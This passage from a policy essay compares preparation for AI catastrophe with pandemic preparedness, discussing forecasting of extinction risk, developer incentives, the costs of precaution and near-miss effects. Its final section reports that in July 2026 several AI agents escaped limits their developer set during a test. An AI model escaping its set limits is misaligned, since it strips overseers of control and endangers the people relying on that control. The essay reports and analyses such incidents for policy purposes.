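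The statement only ranks the danger. The argument that governments will neglect it, as they neglected pandemic preparedness, rests on the record of official warnings. Governments have named serious AI harms in advance, as they did a respiratory pandemic. No single official is clearly responsible for the response to a loss of control, just as no one person was responsible for pandemic planning in Cameron's government. The register also leads planners to consider a disaster's consequences before its causes.

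The incentives that discouraged spending on pandemic preparedness also apply to AI, whether or not it resembles a virus, because a minister who prevents an AI disaster will have no visible result to show voters.

However, COVID-19 is memorable because the warning came true, and governments have also received many warnings of disasters that never happened. Because of this selection bias, someone who reasons only from the pandemic will conclude that governments should have listened to every warning. Acting on a reasonable warning can also do harm, as the 1976 vaccination programme did.

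### A danger without a historical frequency

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most detailed case against using probability estimates for AI catastrophe in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They considered three ways to justify such an estimate.

One way to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction is to count past cases, as a car insurer does. No AI system has caused anything close to extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject comparisons with other events, such as the extinction of animal species, as too different to supply a rate. Another way is to calculate from a tested theory, as astronomers can for an asteroid, but nobody has such a theory of how AI will develop. The remaining way is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard a number based on judgement alone as a feeling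 made to look precise, and think that governments should not restrict people's freedom on that basis.

They also reject the reply that some forecasters have good records. Those records come from events that happen fairly often, such as elections, and cannot show skill at very small probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, a hundred times too high. When the disaster does not happen, the forecaster's penalty on the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst, is only

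0.01² = 0.0001.

A forecaster could make this mistake for years and still appear to be excellent.

Expert estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on other questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Experts had disagreed far less about the danger from influenza.

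The contrast with pandemics is smaller than it first appears, because the British estimate of 3% a year rested on only three pandemics. By the usual statistical test, three events in a hundred years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.8% a year.

For coronaviruses the record was thinner still. Unless the pandemic of 1889 was one, planners in 2019 had no confirmed case to count. Yet if the chance had been 3% a year, a century without a coronavirus pandemic would still have occurred with a probability of

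0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about one time in twenty. A clean record was therefore poor grounds for assuming that such a disease would stay small. The same sum is even less informative for AI. ChatGPT, which brought modern AI to the general public, appeared in November 2022. Four years without a catastrophe would happen one time in twenty even if the yearly chance were 53%, since

0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05.

The years so far without an AI disaster cannot show that the danger is low, particularly as the systems change every year, but that is not evidence that the danger is high.

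British officials also score events that have never happened. The 2026 matrix includes "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies". For deliberate attacks, according to the previous edition, analysts weigh the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then turn the result into a percentage with a confidence rating. They could use a similar method for AI, based partly on laboratory tests of what models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that this is still personal judgement and that a grid makes it look more solid than it is. That objection would also apply to several existing entries, which ministers still plan for.

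The writer Scott Alexander had defended such estimates a few months before the essay, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argued that people who refuse to give a number still have to say that something is "unlikely" or "quite possible", which expresses the same judgement more vaguely. This is persuasive for discussion, because numbers let readers see how far two experts disagree. It does not resolve the narrower objection that a government needs better grounds than one person's opinion before it imposes large burdens.

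How precise a probability needs to be depends on what a measure costs. The top economic category in the British register is damage of tens of billions of pounds. For a disaster costing £20 billion, the £27 million research fund would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of the disaster by

£27 million ÷ £20 billion ≈ 0.14%,

or about one in 740. Nobody can say whether the research will achieve that, but a minister need not choose between 3% and 0.38% to consider it worth trying. A ban on training more capable models would cost far more, and there the choice between the two figures could decide the matter.

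Narayanan and Kapoor reach a partly similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They recommend making society more resilient, for instance through better cyber defences and incident reporting, because such measures help under many assumptions. They and people who fear extinction disagree most sharply about restricting who may develop AI. A government could therefore close the gaps in its emergency plans without first settling the argument about extinction.

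### Developers who issue the warnings

Prevention should be easier with advanced AI than with a pandemic virus, which has no manufacturer. Companies build advanced AI deliberately, earn money from it and know more about the newest systems than any government does. Officials can require these companies to test a model before release. Much of the computing power is also in a few large data centres run by identifiable firms.

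Some warnings about AI come from companies that sell it, which makes the warnings harder to judge. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's main AI research team, argued in 2023 that some large companies were encouraging fear of human extinction because they wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors.

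A warning can be true even when the person giving it has a commercial interest. The German supplier who warned of a run on masks in February 2020 stood to profit from one, and he was right. It is better to check such a warning independently than to dismiss it, and the AI Security Institute exists to do that checking. But the institute relies on companies to give it access voluntarily, and a company can be frank about danger in general and still withhold the results of a particular test.

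Pandemic planners also rarely faced opposition from companies protecting their profits. Taiwan's count of its isolation rooms, for example, cost no industry money. A rule that delays an AI model, however, may cost its developer a great deal, and the company can hire lobbyists or threaten to invest elsewhere. Governments also have conflicting aims, since the American threat assessment presents leadership in AI as a national advantage and the officials who warn about control also want their country to move quickly.

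### The costs of mistaken precaution

Unneeded pandemic preparations mostly waste money. Masks expire, and staff train for an outbreak that does not come. Some of the spending is still useful, since a laboratory can also test for ordinary diseases. The harm was more serious when governments acted on people directly, as in the 1976 vaccination campaign or the long school closures of 2020.

The harm from mistaken restrictions on AI would be less visible, because it would consist of treatments, services and growth that never appeared. The UK government lists better diagnosis, new drugs and higher tax revenue among the benefits of using AI safely. A country that acted alone could also lose business to others without making the world any safer. These are good reasons to require stronger evidence for slowing AI development than for buying masks.

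They are much weaker reasons to neglect emergency planning. An exercise in which ministers, companies and regulators practise responding to a loss of control over AI would not delay any product. Neither would naming a lead official or agreeing whom a developer should telephone at night. The cheapest preparations neglected before COVID-19 were of this kind.

The International AI Safety Report calls the problem of when to act an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may choose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may already have occurred. Pandemic planners had the same problem with school closures, but they could use a century of outbreaks to judge what was likely to work.

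### Whether the incidents of 2026 resemble SARS and MERS

In July 2026 several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits that their developer, OpenAI, had set for a test. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the event when it asked Narayan for an update in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Politicians now had a specific example of a danger that many of them had known only from reports.

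This is some of what SARS and MERS gave Taiwan and South Korea, but the political pressure is much weaker. Deaths from MERS pushed South Korean lawmakers to act, whereas the July incident had no known deaths. A minister faces less pressure when a committee writes to ask for an explanation than when the public has watched an outbreak spread through its hospitals and demands that somebody lose their job.

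Korean and Taiwanese officials gained practical experience by managing the outbreaks themselves, but in an AI incident much of this work falls to the developer's own engineers. Governments will learn from the incident only if companies have to share what happened, as the European and Californian rules require in serious cases.

It is also uncertain how long the lessons would remain useful. South Korea could adapt its testing system from MERS to COVID-19 because both diseases are caused by coronaviruses that laboratories detect with the same technique. A safeguard that stops one generation of AI agents may fail against the next. Arrangements such as a duty to report and a team that can respond at any hour should last longer.

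An incident that ends without serious harm may even make people less careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to decide whether an imaginary Mars rover should drive on through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier drives had ended safely only by luck were more willing to take the risk. Officials could likewise conclude from the events of July that the existing safeguards had worked. South Korea escaped serious harm from SARS in 2003, but its hospitals and laboratories were still not ready for MERS.
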